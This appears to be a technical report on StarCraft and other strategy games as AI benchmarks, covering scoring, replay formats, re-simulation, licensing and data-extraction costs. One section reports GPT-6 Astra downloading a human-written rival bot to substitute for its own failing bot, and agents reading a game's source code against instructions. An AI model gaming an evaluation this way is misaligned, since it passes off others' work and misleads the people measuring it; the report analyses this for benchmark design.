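Version 0.2 also changed the scoring. For the first version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) computed Elo ratings from a tournament in which all 62 bots played one another, then converted them to a scale on which the weakest demonstration bot scored 0 and Stardust 100. These ratings depend on which bots take part, which makes it hard to compare this year's models with next year's. Version 0.2 solves this problem by scoring models against 13 fixed bots, but the models also practise against those bots. A future model could therefore raise its score by tuning its bot to their weaknesses without writing a better bot in general.

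### The model that downloaded a rival

On 2 October 2026, StarSkirmish held a live contest between bots by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. Astra's bot did badly. Kicevski's *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (2026) reports that Astra then downloaded Stardust and tried to use it in place of its own bot. IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026) reports that the programmer Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen developed Stardust in 2020. McPheeters undid the change, let Astra continue, and announced a few hours later that the repaired bot could beat top-tier bots. This may mean occasional wins, like the 7% in the benchmark two weeks later.

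Kicevski leaves open whether this was cheating, although the task was to build a bot. The answer hardly matters for measurement, because a score Astra achieved with Stardust would have measured Nielsen's work.

Any benchmark with public solutions is vulnerable to copying. In version 0.2 the models have no internet access, so they can't download a bot during the hour. But they may have learned the code of published bots in training, and copying from memory is harder to detect than a download. It is also hard to say how much borrowing is too much, because human authors build on one another's code (Steamhammer is built on the open-source UAlbertaBot) and StarSkirmish provides three bots for the models to study.

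Researchers can avoid public solutions by choosing a game that has few or none. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a relatively obscure board game because models are unlikely to have memorised it. Huang and Xiao tested their coding agents on a small dungeon game that they had written themselves and never published. Programs that a model wrote in one go, without trying the game, won at most 27% of the time on average. Access to the game raised the win rate by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model, so most of the better programs' success came from what the agents learned by experiment. Even with a private game, the agent read the source code in 30 of 292 trials, although the instructions discouraged it. This brought no measurable advantage.

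### The case for other games

A game that nobody else plays has no rated human players or strong, independently written bots. Several groups have still moved away from StarCraft, mostly for reasons other than memorisation.

Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *TEXTCRAFT*, object that StarCraft II was designed for human eyes and hands, so a language model can play it only through an added interface. Some interfaces leave combat to scripts, which hides the model's tactics, and others require so many small actions that its strategy hardly shows. In the game TextCraft, a model reads the situation as text and gives orders directly to units on a grid of 32 × 32 squares. It still has to gather resources, develop technology, scout through a fog of war and fight. The game waits for the models' responses. A match costs between $0.23 and $6.93 per model.

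Eighteen models played 900 matches, with win rates from 4% to 96%. A model may lose at StarCraft because it misunderstood its interface. To check for this, the researchers gave nine of the models, ranging from the best to the worst, 200 questions about positions in the game. All nine answered at least 96% correctly, so differences in play did not come from trouble reading the text.

It is less clear whether TextCraft will stay difficult. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 matches, including all 93 in which it attacked early with an army built around one type of soldier. Artiles and colleagues see no single best strategy, since other models won in different ways and Claude Fable beat Astra's opening three times. But hardly anyone has had time to look for unbeatable strategies in TextCraft, whereas players have been looking for them in StarCraft for more than 20 years.

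*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the RTS game Beyond All Reason because it is larger than StarCraft II, with 554 types of units and buildings compared with 96, and up to 2,000 units per player. The game also automatically handles details such as choosing targets, which leaves more of the strategic decisions to the model. The benchmark includes team matches, four-player free-for-alls, and five small scenarios that each emphasise one skill, such as defending several places at once. A group of language models can design further scenarios on request. Kim and colleagues found that current models struggled where people succeeded, particularly when the models had to cooperate with allies or face several opponents.

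StarCraft II allows up to eight players, although most benchmarks use two. RTSGameBench is limited to its game's built-in opponents, at fixed levels, and it pauses the game while the model computes its next action. The developers included the pauses to measure strategy rather than speed, but they remove the time pressure that makes StarCraft hard for language models.

The benchmark in *From Winning to Understanding* uses another RTS game, Red Alert. It varies the rules, which makes memorised strategies less useful, and measures how well a model follows human instructions during a match.

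Huang and Xiao see practical advantages in small games. A trial of their dungeon game takes seconds, while a full match of a large strategy game can take minutes or hours. The same program also gets the same result every time in the dungeon game. When they reran StarCraft II matches, only 252 of 272 reruns had the original result, and they attribute the differing results to differences between builds of the game. They still kept StarCraft II and the strategy game Civilization in their tests, because in those games an improvement counts only if it becomes part of a program that can win a whole match.

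### Whether the skill carries over

Vinyals and colleagues concluded that AlphaStar's success suggests general-purpose learning algorithms "may have a substantial effect on complex real-world problems". Their examples were personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics, where programs must also make decisions in real time with incomplete information. DeepMind also expected the methods to work in many other domains.

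These claims concern the methods, since AlphaStar's network can only play StarCraft II. All the evidence for them comes from the game, and applying them to other problems relies on an argument from similarity. But AlphaStar trained in the same software in which it later played, and could lose millions of matches with no consequence beyond the computing time used. A self-driving car has no exact copy of the road to practise on, and its mistakes can kill people.

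In September, McPheeters argued that language models' scores on StarSkirmish reflected long-term reasoning and programming skill, because they correlated strongly with scores on four public coding benchmarks. By October, scores on version 0.2 still correlated with those on a test of olympiad programming and one of unusual machine-learning tasks, but their rank correlation with a widely used index of general ability was only 0.26. McPheeters suggests that companies may have tuned their models to the best-known benchmarks. Chance could also explain the low correlation, because with nine models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Even a high correlation with other tests would not show that the skill is useful at work.

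Huang and Xiao tested more directly whether skill carries over within a game by running finished programs under conditions the agents had not developed them for. The Astra program that did best against the strongest StarCraft II difficulty level won 59 of 60 matches across all ten levels. The programs Astra had developed against Elite, three levels lower, won at most one match in six against the strongest level. In Civilization, Astra's programs won every match in the setting they were written for and 74% of the decided matches in seven other settings. They did worse mainly when a second opponent joined.

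Artiles and colleagues tested whether advice drawn from practice matches helps a model against new opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in their tournament, played scripted opponents on a single map, and a stronger model turned these matches into a short handbook. Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament matches against Claude Sonnet 5. With the handbook, it won 55% of matches, although it had never practised against Sonnet. Haiku won no matches with a handbook that the stronger model wrote from the rules alone, so the benefit came from the practice matches. Against Claude Opus 5, which adapted to its opponent, Haiku still won no matches.

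Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) treats learning a game as a stand-in for learning unfamiliar tasks in general. Epoch AI's July results showed little evidence that models improved by playing the same board game repeatedly. Haiku's progress doesn't contradict this, because a stronger model drew the lessons for it. Neither experiment included a practical task, so it remains untested whether a model that learns a strategy game well would also learn a job well.

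## What a replay file records and how a match is rebuilt from it

AlphaStar's training began with imitating human players, which required knowing what they saw before each command. A replay doesn't store this, but the game can reconstruct it from what the file does store.

### The contents of a StarCraft II replay

A StarCraft II replay is an archive in Blizzard's own MPQ format, a single file that contains several others, like a zip file. The open-source Python library sc2reader reads replays, and its documentation, *What is in a Replay?*, sorts the important files inside them into three groups.

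| Group | Files in the archive | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | initData, details, attributes.events | players, races, map, game speed and other settings |
| Players' input | game.events | commands, selections of units, camera movements |
| Players' input | message.events | chat messages and signals on the overview map |
| Engine's output | tracker.events | summaries of each economy, and a log of units, buildings and research |

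*SC2EGSET* (Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2022), which describes a dataset of tournament replays, shows decoded excerpts from a match between two Zerg players. The header records the game version, 3.4.0.44401, and the length, 7,855 game steps (5 minutes 51 seconds). Other fields give the date (29 July 2016), the map and its size (152 × 152 squares), where each player started, and who won.

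The commands are harder to read. At step 12 one player selected a unit with the tag 56885249, and at step 15 the same player used ability 188, without a target. The second command doesn't specify which unit should carry it out, so a parser has to track the current selection. It also needs the game's data tables to identify ability 188. A replay lists the data files it depends on, such as the map and the rules of the current patch, but doesn't contain them.

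The tag is the unit's place in the engine's list multiplied by 2^18 (262,144), plus a count that distinguishes successive units in the same place. Here, 217 × 262,144 + 1 = 56,885,249. Tracker events list the place and the count separately, so a parser has to combine them before it can connect a command with the unit's later death.

The file includes commands that failed, according to sc2reader's *Game Events*. If a player sends a worker to build a Barracks and the enemy kills the worker on the way, the replay still contains the build command. It contains no commands from the built-in computer opponent, because the engine can recompute that opponent's decisions. Chat messages are timestamped too. In the example from sc2-datasets' *Data example*, a player wrote "glhf" ("good luck, have fun") at step 219, about ten seconds into the match.

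The game can play a match back without the tracker events. Blizzard added them in 2013 with patch 2.0.8, and Valenta's *StarCraft II Patch 2.0.8 Replay File Enhancements* presented them as a help to players who analyse their matches. Before that, sc2reader's developers had to write their own simulations and guess at most of the information these events contain.

One type of tracker event summarises a player's economy in 39 numbers, including minerals in hand, the rate of gathering, the number of workers, and the value of what the player has lost and destroyed. At the start of the example match, a player has 50 minerals and 12 workers. sc2reader's *Tracker Events* gives the interval between summaries as 10 seconds. These seconds are measured at the game's "Normal" speed of 16 steps per second, so at the usual, faster speed of play a summary appears about every 7 seconds. An average match of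 15,000 steps has about 94 summaries for each player.

Other tracker events record when a unit appears, a building is completed or research ends. In the example, a Drone (the Zerg worker) appeared at position (23, 17) at step 652. The engine also logs a "death" when two units merge into one, so a simple count of deaths overstates losses.

About every 11 seconds of play, the engine records the positions of some units. According to *s2protocol* (2013), the replay decoder from the game's publisher, Blizzard, it includes only units that have dealt or taken damage, and at most 256 at a time. It stores their coordinates in steps of four squares, so on the example map it places each unit in one of 38 × 38 blocks.

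The replay file therefore omits most of the game state, above all the position and health of every unit at every moment. It also doesn't record the path a unit took, how many minerals a player had between two summaries, or which enemies a player could see.

### Why the commands are enough for the game

The engine can fill these gaps because it is deterministic. The same starting conditions and the same commands at the same steps always lead to the same game state. GraylinKim's *SC2replay Documentation* gives the example of five Marines, which will always take the same path when sent from the same positions to the same destination.

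StarCraft II has some randomness. It slightly varies the delay between a Marine's shots so that a large group doesn't fire in unison, and when two attacks fall on the same step, it decides at random which takes effect first. The computer calculates these random numbers with a formula from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always produces the same series. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) accordingly describes a replay as the list of all players' actions plus the random seed.

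In online RTS play, each player's computer typically calculates the whole match, and the computers exchange only commands, which take up far less data than the state of hundreds of units. The same commands must produce exactly the same result on every computer, because even a slight difference would soon leave the players in different matches. Wildfire Games' *High-level simulation system requirements*, written for another RTS game, therefore specifies that hardware, operating system and timing must not affect the simulation, and that the computers must share a synchronised random number generator. A game that works this way can produce a replay by saving the commands that the computers already exchange.

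A toy game shows how the reconstruction works. A player starts with 40 minerals and one worker, who gathers one mineral per step. A soldier costs 50 minerals, appears at square 0 ten steps after the order, and walks one square per step. An enemy worker with 8 health stands at square 10. For each shot, the game replaces its random number r with (5r + 3) mod 16, the remainder after dividing 5r + 3 by 16. The shot then does 5 + (r mod 4) damage, using the new r. The replay contains the starting conditions, the seed r = 7, and the four commands in the second column of the table. The other columns give the state immediately after each command.

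| Step | Command | Minerals | Soldier | Enemy worker's health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 40 | none | 8 |
| 10 | train a soldier | 0 | ready at step 20 | 8 |
| 30 | train a soldier | 20 | at square 0; second order refused | 8 |
| 40 | walk to square 8 | 30 | at square 0, setting off | 8 |
| 50 | shoot at the worker | 40 | at square 8 | 1 |

At step 10 the player has gathered 10 minerals, exactly enough for the soldier. At step 30 the player has only 20 minerals, so the second order fails, which nobody could tell from the command alone. The shot at step 50 uses r = (5 × 7 + 3) mod 16 = 6 and does 5 + 2 = 7 damage. The same rules give the state between commands. At step 45, for example, the player has 35 minerals and the soldier is at square 5.

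With a seed of 4, the shot would do 8 damage and kill the worker, and any later commands would run in a match that differs from the recorded one. A change in the rules can also alter the match. For example, if a soldier cost 55 minerals, the first order would fail and the second would succeed. A replay therefore has to be run in the game version that produced it.

A chess score sheet also lists moves without positions, but anyone who knows the rules can set up the position after move 20 in a few minutes, because each move changes only one or two pieces. In StarCraft, most changes happen without a new command. Workers keep mining, soldiers shoot at enemies that come into range, and units walk around one another. Blizzard's engine contains the exact rules for this behavior, and nobody could apply them by hand to hundreds of units over 15,000 steps.

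To show a match at the ten-minute mark, the engine has to calculate the first ten minutes. For this reason, as GraylinKim noted in 2012, the game's own replay viewer could run at eight times normal speed but couldn't skip forward.

### Parsing and re-simulation

Researchers can get data out of a replay by parsing the file or by re-simulating the match. Parsing decodes the file without running the game, so it requires only a program that can read the format. It is also faster. One parser listed on Lib.rs, a catalogue of software in the programming language Rust, processes 3,600 files in about 30 seconds, while Ferenczi and colleagues needed 47 seconds to re-simulate a single match.

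Re-simulation runs the replay in the game engine. A program starts the game version that matches the replay, loads the file and sets whose view to follow. It then advances the match by a set number of steps, gets an observation from the engine, saves it, and repeats this until the match ends. *StarCraftImage* (Kulinski, Waytowich and colleagues, 2023) reports that the engine supplies the location, owner, type and health of every unit, and the parts of the map each player can see.

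Ma, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Esports World Model Dataset*, ran each replay twice, once from each player's side with the fog of war on, and saved an observation at every game step. Nine minutes into a tournament match between Protoss and Zerg, both runs show an Archon, a strong Protoss unit, at the same position with 10 health and 350 shield points. Separate runs of a deterministic engine should agree in this way. Only the Protoss player's observation includes the Archon's orders. It also includes two other Protoss units that the fog hides from the opponent.

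The observations also contain snapshots of enemy buildings that the player can no longer see. When a building disappears into the fog, the engine keeps a snapshot of its type and position. Ma and colleagues warn that the snapshot may remain after the building is gone, so a researcher who treats it as a current sighting may record a building that no longer exists.

Re-simulating a match recovers the game state better than the players' input. Parsing the replay file gives the original input, but during re-simulation the engine translates the recorded commands into the format of its programming interface, and the two formats don't match perfectly. For instance, a player draws a selection rectangle on a tilted view of the battlefield, but one version of the interface shows the map from directly above, so the rectangle may not cover quite the same area.

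| Research question | Parsing | Re-simulation |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do players give commands, and how do they select units? | yes | yes, with small errors in selections |
| In what order did a player construct buildings? | yes, with tracker events | yes |
| How did each economy develop? | about every 7 seconds | at every game step |
| Where was the army between battles? | no | yes |
| How did units move and lose health in a battle? | rough positions only | yes |
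| What could a player see when making a decision? | no | yes |
| What does a good player do in a given situation? | commands without the situation | yes |
| What would have happened after a different decision? | no | no |

A replay covers only the match that took place, so neither method can answer the last question. People can take over from a replay at a chosen point, and the game then switches from the recorded commands to live ones, but the result depends on how they play.

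The entries for parsing assume the file has tracker events. *Replays*, a course page from Linköping University, mentions that replays downloaded through Blizzard's research interface for version 4.6.2 lack these events. From such files, a parser can list the buildings a player ordered but can't confirm that they were finished.

Where the tracker events exist, they can be enough to answer a question about the economy without the position of any unit. Białecki and colleagues used only the economic summaries to predict the winners of about 11,000 tournament matches that lasted at least nine minutes. The best of their three methods was right 84.9% of the time with one player's averages over the whole match, and 90.7% with both players' averages. These figures don't measure how early a result can be predicted, because the averages include the final minutes, when the loser's army and economy may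 already be collapsing.

### Robertson and Watson's pipeline for Brood War

Brood War replays work on the same principle, except that each file also includes the map. StarCraft AI's *StarCraft Brood War Data Mining* lists eight programs for extracting data from them. Four only parse the files, two only re-simulate the matches, and two do both.

Parsing a replay and re-simulating it each provide information that the other lacks. The researchers who first parsed Brood War replays, in 2008, had to infer the state of the match from the construction commands. Synnaeve and Bessière re-simulated thousands of replays in 2012, which gave them the state but not the commands, because BWAPI reports what a unit is doing and not what the player ordered. They had to look for changes in the units' behaviour and try to discard those that no player had caused.

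In *An Improved Dataset and Extraction Process for Starcraft AI*, Robertson and Watson (2014) took the commands from the replay file and the game state from the engine. Their parser first cleaned up the commands. Players can store a group of units under a number key and recall it later, so the parser replaced each recall with a list of the units in the group. The list could include units that had since died, because the file doesn't record deaths. When a player made several selections in a row, the parser kept only the last, since the others had no effect. Spectators in Brood War had to join as players, so the parser removed the participants with the fewest actions until two were left. If the file showed a player leaving, the parser recorded the one who stayed longer as the winner.

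In a separate run, StarCraft played back the match while another part of the program read the state through BWAPI and saved it to a database. It saved the terrain once, and every second it saved any changes in the players' resources, in about 100 attributes of each unit, and in which units each player could see. To find a unit's health at the five-minute mark, a researcher looks up the last change in its health recorded before then. Researchers can reconstruct almost the complete match this way, from either side and to the nearest second.

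A one-second interval is too long to capture the fastest micromanagement, so Robertson and Watson also tried saving the state either four times as often during combat or whenever a player gave a command. Because each option roughly doubled the size of the data, they kept the fixed interval for the published dataset.

Their data contained far fewer commands than Synnaeve and Bessière's but described them more accurately. It no longer counted attacks that units had begun on their own as the player's decisions. It also included some real commands that the earlier data lacked, such as those that set where a factory's new units should go. The commands and the re-simulated match could also be checked against each other. If the commands referred to units that didn't exist in the re-simulated match, the playback had gone wrong, for example because the replay came from an older version of the game.

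### SC2Tools, a parser pipeline for StarCraft II

*SC2Tools* (Białecki, Białecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of programs that only parse StarCraft II replays. The programs are meant to make match data accessible to researchers with little programming experience, for instance in psychology. Tournament organisers often pack replays in nested folders whose names include information such as the tournament stage. The first script moves all the files into one folder and saves the old folder names in a separate list.

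The main program, SC2InfoExtractorGo, then takes each replay through these steps:

1. It opens the archive and decodes it with an existing library, pkg.go.dev's *s2prot*, which selects the right description of the format from the game's build number.
2. It compares details that the file holds in more than one place, such as the map name, the number of players and the game version.
3. It can apply a further check to ranked one-on-one matches and discard game modes the researcher doesn't want.
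4. It extracts and tidies the data, and calculates a short summary of the match.
5. If the researcher wishes, it sends each player's nickname to a separate program, which returns an identifier to use instead.

If a replay fails at one of these steps, the program reports the reason and produces no data for that file. It converts the other replays to JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read. Another program, SC2_Datasets, loads the JSON files into PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

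SC2Tools never runs the game, so it can't recover what the replay leaves out. Ferenczi and colleagues object that the SC2EGSet dataset, which was made with SC2Tools, lacks most of the game state. Białecki and colleagues acknowledge that their parsed data doesn't show exact unit positions. They also published the original replays and recommend re-simulating them for any study that needs those positions.

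## Obtaining usable files: licences, game versions and damaged recordings

To re-simulate a match, a researcher needs an undamaged replay, the game version and map that the players used, and permission to use all of these. Replays are plentiful, but many fail to meet one of these requirements.

### Where replays come from

Blizzard's packs of ladder matches are the largest source of StarCraft II recordings. Blizzard groups them by game version and provides a script to download them. According to Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived*, packs for a new version may be delayed, because a patch can change the replay format.

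The game records each match automatically, and most tournaments require the recording in case of a dispute or technical failure. Organisers often publish these replay files after the event. For SC2EGSet, Białecki and colleagues searched Liquipedia (a wiki about professional gaming), the replay site Spawning Tool, Reddit, Twitter and the organisers' websites, and downloaded each replay pack by hand. The collection includes only tournaments whose organisers chose to publish their replays. The original files are available together as *SC2ReSet*, a 4.5 GB download, so other researchers don't have to repeat the search.

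Brood War replays are spread across community websites. StarCraft AI lists GosuGamers, which had 7,930 replays when it stopped adding new ones in 2013, and RepDepot, which had more than 56,600 and is now offline. The site bwreplays.com compiled replays from the others, so downloading from several sites will produce duplicates. StarCraft AI recommends comparing the files' hashes, which are short codes computed from their contents. This finds exact copies, but not slightly different files of the same match.

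### What Blizzard permits

Blizzard's End User License Agreement (2024) lets customers use its games for personal, non-commercial entertainment. Without Blizzard's permission, they may not run bots, create derivative works, or use software that reads or "mines" information the games generate or store. Read literally, the last rule would cover a parser that opens a replay. The agreement also forbids using the games with unauthorised cloud computing services, which could rule out re-simulating thousands of matches on rented servers.

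Blizzard has a separate AI and Machine Learning License for StarCraft II. Blizzard offers Linux versions of the game, maps and replay packs on a page reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. To open these files, users must type the password "iagreetotheeula", which counts as accepting the licence. Blizzard describes its programming interface as a tool for developing scripted bots, machine-learning bots and replay analysis, so the licence evidently allows some uses that the general agreement forbids by default.

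The right to redistribute tournament replays is less clear, because the sites that offered them gave no terms for it. Białecki and colleagues decided that they needed no further permission, since the organisers had already shared the files with the public. They followed the AI licence and contacted Blizzard before releasing their processed data. Their 2022 preprint lists a Creative Commons licence that excludes commercial use, but the published version of 2023 lists one that allows it. Both versions give compliance with Blizzard's terms as the reason, so a company can't tell from the dataset's licence alone what it may do with the data. Białecki and colleagues tell users of their later toolset, SC2Tools, to check whether Blizzard's agreement permits their particular use.

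### Players without names

Because Blizzard removes the names from ladder replays, researchers can't tell which matches the same person played. They can still select matches by player rating, but they can't follow a player's improvement over a season or see how that player changes strategy after losing to a familiar opponent.

Missing names also make it harder to test a model on new players. Suppose one person played in 300 of a pack's 1,000 matches. If a researcher randomly splits the matches into training and test sets, this person will appear in both. The model may then do well in the test partly because it has learned that player's habits. With names or stable identifiers, the researcher could put all 300 matches in the same set.

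Brood War replays contain usernames, but players can change them as often as they like. Lin and colleagues therefore give no statistics on individual players for their dataset, STARDATA. SC2EGSet keeps each player's unique ID, so a researcher can follow professionals across tournaments as long as those players use the same account.

Laboratories that record their own participants can use the anonymisation service in SC2Tools, which replaces each player's name with an identifier that stays the same across matches. A separate setting anonymises the chat, where players may address each other by name. Replacing nicknames gives little protection in recordings of public tournaments, because anyone can identify the players by comparing the date, map and result with published records.

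### How a patch breaks a replay

The engine recalculates every battle when it plays a recording, so it reaches the original result only under the original rules. Lin and colleagues give the example of a Brood War patch that changes the strength of some units, so that a player loses a battle they had originally won and then tries to control an army that no longer exists.

In an invented example, ten soldiers fight ten enemies. Everyone has 40 health, all shoot at the same moments, and each soldier fights one opponent. The player's soldiers do 10 damage per shot and the enemies do 9.

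1. In the recorded match, the fourth volley kills all ten enemies. The player's soldiers survive with 4 health each.
2. A later patch reduces the damage of the player's soldiers from 10 to 9, and a researcher runs the old replay in the new version. After four volleys, all twenty soldiers have 4 health left. The fifth volley kills them all.
3. The next command in the file sends the ten survivors to attack the enemy base. They are dead, so nothing happens.
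4. In the recorded match, the attack destroyed the opponent's production buildings, so the opponent stopped ordering new soldiers. In the re-simulated match, the buildings are intact but idle, because the file contains no more orders for them.
5. Two minutes later the opponent resigns, as in the recorded match, but now from a base that nobody has attacked.

Lin and colleagues describe such matches as essentially halted or looping until one player leaves. The commands and the winner are still correct, but the game states between them are wrong. A behaviour-cloning program trained on these matches would learn to order an attack when it has no army, and a value function would learn that a player with an undamaged base is about to lose.

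### Finding the right engine and map

Blizzard's download page lists 18 Linux versions of StarCraft II, from 3.16.1 to 4.10, and ladder maps up to the third season of 2019. It links directly to only two replay packs, both for version 3.16.1. Later packs are available through the download script, which Ferenczi and colleagues used to obtain the matches from version 4.9.2. The *Replay Data* page in the documentation for their conversion program, sc2-serializer, was online in April 2026 and still described the packs and the matching game versions as downloadable. This is good evidence that the official files were still available, but the page is undated, so researchers should test the downloads before planning a project around them.

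The Linux versions of StarCraft II have not kept up with the game. In *Question about SC2 map setting in starter kit*, a forum thread online in May 2026, the organisers of an AI competition say that 4.10 is still the latest Linux version. They run it "headless", without graphics. It can't load newer official maps, so they adapted one with a patch written by volunteers. This lets bots play new matches on the map, but it doesn't help with replays from later versions of the game, which also need those versions' rules.

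Researchers therefore have to re-simulate newer matches on Windows. For their Esports World Model Dataset of October 2026, Ma and colleagues loaded each replay in the matching Windows build of the game. Their tournament matches come from versions 5.0.14 and 5.0.15. sc2-serializer also runs on Windows and includes a script that starts many copies of the game, each with its own connection, to process replays in parallel.

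StarCraft II replays don't contain their maps. Many tournament replays need a map or minor game version that the researcher doesn't have, and Blizzard's command-line program for running replays can't download either. As sc2-serializer explains, someone has to open each affected replay in the normal game, wait for the download and leave the match. The game shows a small preview of the map if the necessary data is already there, so the researcher can tell which replays to skip. The developer spent many hours on this and would have shared the downloaded files, but assumed that Blizzard's terms prohibited it. Even with all the data in place, some replays freeze at the same point every time, for unknown reasons.

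Because of such difficulties, researchers often use only a few versions. Mathieu and colleagues limited their benchmark to versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2 "for technical reasons", which left nearly 5 million of about 20 million public matches. Even this range includes two balance patches, Blizzard's adjustments to the strength of units and races. Running each replay in its own version prevents broken playback, but the combined data still comes from matches played under slightly different rules. Mathieu and colleagues considered the differences small enough to ignore. That assumption is reasonable for neighbouring versions but riskier for a collection that covers many years.

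Brood War replays contain their maps, so only the game version is a problem. BWAPI needs replays from version 1.16.1. One of the collections listed by StarCraft AI has 5,493 replays, but some come from earlier versions and don't work with BWAPI.

Ordinary players have the same trouble with later updates. In *Broken replays since 1.23.0 Can this issue pls get some attention*, a post on Blizzard's forum, a player with more than 100 older replays complained that StarCraft 1.23.0 no longer played them properly. The player had no way to run an older version of the game. Another user recommended RepMastered, a website that analyses replays from all versions without running the game. Like any parser, it can't recover the full game states.

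Lin and colleagues found that re-simulating Brood War worked reliably only on Windows. They therefore extracted the game states once and stored them in a format readable on any common operating system. Users of the resulting dataset, STARDATA, need Windows and a copy of StarCraft only if they want to extract something new.

### STARDATA's filters

Many of STARDATA's replays come from bwreplays.com, which accepted files from anyone. Lin and colleagues identify two sources of bad data. Some replays come from older versions of the game and break during playback. Others play back correctly, but the players weren't trying to win. For example, two players may cooperate to test how units behave in a particular situation.

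Lin and colleagues checked that every replay would run in StarCraft and BWAPI. This check excludes unreadable files, but a replay can run to the end even if its battles play out incorrectly, so they added two filters.

The first removes all matches from before 25 November 2008, when patch 1.16 was released. Some people continued to play on older patches after that, so a match's date doesn't prove which version the players used.

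The other filter removes matches in which, during the second half, players spend less than 70% of the minerals and gas they collect. Lin and colleagues don't explain why they chose this measure, but it makes sense because workers keep mining without new orders, while every purchase requires a command that the game can carry out. Suppose a player collected 4,000 minerals in the second half of the original match and spent 3,600 of them, or 90%. In a broken playback, the same player might lose the Barracks early, so later orders to train soldiers there would fail. If the player then spent only 1,000 minerals, or 25%, the filter would remove the match. It can also remove matches in which players stop building because they are only experimenting.

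Lin and colleagues watched several matches that people had played on older patches after the cut-off date, and saw that the spending filter would remove most of them. This check does not fully support their description of the finished dataset as containing only valid replays. A match whose playback goes wrong shortly before the end could easily pass the filter, because the players have already spent most of their resources by then. An experiment in which both players keep spending could also pass.

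The filter also removes some valid matches, which tend to be very one-sided or to involve players who don't know the rules well enough to manage their resources. In a one-sided match, the loser may have nowhere left to spend minerals, and the winner may no longer need to spend them. STARDATA therefore probably contains too few hopeless positions and too little beginner play. This matters little for a study of expert build orders, but more for a program that has to recognise when it is losing or for a study of how beginners learn. Lin and colleagues don't report how many matches each filter removed, so the size of these gaps is unknown.

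### SC2EGSet's checks

Patches affect SC2EGSet less because Białecki and colleagues only parsed the replay files. The game engine wrote each replay's log of units and economies during the original match, so later changes to a unit's strength can't alter it. They had difficulty with damaged files and inconsistent labels.

SC2Tools first moves the files out of their nested folders. Files from different folders can have the same name, such as "Game 1", and would overwrite each other, so the program gives each file a unique name based on a hash. A list of the original folders still shows whether a match was a semi-final.

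Map names needed a similar correction, because replays don't always give them in English. Without translation, a program would count one map with two names as two maps. Białecki and colleagues downloaded every map that appears in the replays and wrote a program to read the translations stored in the map files. A parser doesn't need the map files for anything else.

The integrity check compares the duplicate copies of five items in each replay:

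- the number of players
- the length of the list of players
- the name of the map
- the game version
- whether Blizzard published the map

The program leaves out a replay if different parts of the file give different game versions, such as 3.4.0 and 4.10, because at least one of them is wrong. For each tournament, a log lists the files that failed this check or that the parser couldn't read.

In the 2023 published version, Białecki and colleagues report that they processed 18,309 matches and obtained 17,895 files, a loss of 414, or 2.3%. The abstract gives 17,930 files and does not explain the difference. Either way, the loss is much smaller than one could expect from a site with unrestricted uploads, because the tournament organisers had collected the replays themselves.

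Even when the copies agree, the match may be unsuitable for research. Białecki and colleagues warn that some replays end early for unknown reasons, and that others may come from matches that didn't count towards the tournament standings. They kept both kinds to preserve the original distribution of the data, and left it to users to remove them.

Technical failures may explain some of the early endings. StarCraft II can resume an interrupted match from its replay, so the first recording may stop while both players still have a chance to win. If a program treats the first player to leave as the loser, it may record a defeat for someone whose computer crashed. A minimum match length would remove some of these files, but it would also remove matches won by an early attack.

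The game changed between 2016 and 2022, and some data fields may contain zero because some versions didn't record that information. A researcher could mistake these zeros for real counts. Comparing a field across game versions can reveal the problem. If it is zero in every match of one version but varies in the next, the zeros are unlikely to reflect how people played.

Białecki and colleagues' winner-prediction experiment also shows why it is useful to count files after every step. They excluded matches shorter than nine minutes, which they describe as roughly the 25th percentile of match length. This should have left about 13,400 of the 17,895 matches, but they report 11,115. Another step probably removed the other 2,300 or so, but they don't identify it in their description of the experiment.

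## The cost of extracting game states, and the datasets that resulted

Even with undamaged replays and the right game version, a researcher who wants game states has to wait for the engine to play every match again. Ferenczi and colleagues timed this for a StarCraft II match of median length. To find the minimum time, they ran a test program that requested observations from the engine and discarded them, which took 44 seconds. Their own converter, sc2-serializer, saves the observations and took 47 seconds. The converter released with AlphaStar Unplugged took 62. Since the engine accounts for 44 of sc2-serializer's 47 seconds, a faster converter could save at most three more seconds on a match of this length.

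### Running many copies of the game

A computer with several processor cores can convert several matches at once. Ferenczi and colleagues ran up to 24 copies on a machine with 16 cores and 64 GB of memory. The table shows how many seconds each copy took to convert the same match.

| Copies running at once | Engine only | sc2-serializer | AlphaStar Unplugged's converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8 | 47.0 | 61.8 |
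| 8 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 68.2 |
| 16 | 83.5 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| 24 | 133.1 | 134.5 | ran out of memory |

The copies slow one another down, but together they get more done. With 16 copies of sc2-serializer, the machine finishes 16 matches every 87.1 seconds, or one every 5.4 seconds. With 24 copies it finishes one every 5.6 seconds, because they still share 16 cores. At the 16-copy rate, 900,000 matches take

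900,000 / 16 × 87.1 seconds ≈ 4.9 million seconds,

or about 57 days. Converting them one at a time would take 490 days. Anyone who runs each match twice to get both players' views, as Ma and colleagues did for their esports dataset, has to double these figures.

Ferenczi and colleagues converted a collection of about this size, mostly ladder matches from version 4.9.2, in about a month. By the calculation above, that would take two such machines. They probably needed more, because long matches raise the average processing time above that of the median match. In another test, sc2-serializer took 3,828 seconds to convert 20 randomly chosen matches on about one core, or 191 seconds per match. If that sample is typical, one 16-core machine would need more than seven months for the whole collection, and finishing in a month would take about eight machines.

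Memory limits how many copies of a converter can run at once. AlphaStar Unplugged's converter typically needs 8 GB per copy, while rented servers and the researchers' own computers usually have about 4 GB per core. The benchmark ran 16 copies of it, but longer matches need more memory, so in practice it can use only about half the cores. sc2-serializer needs less than 4 GB per copy, so it can use every core.

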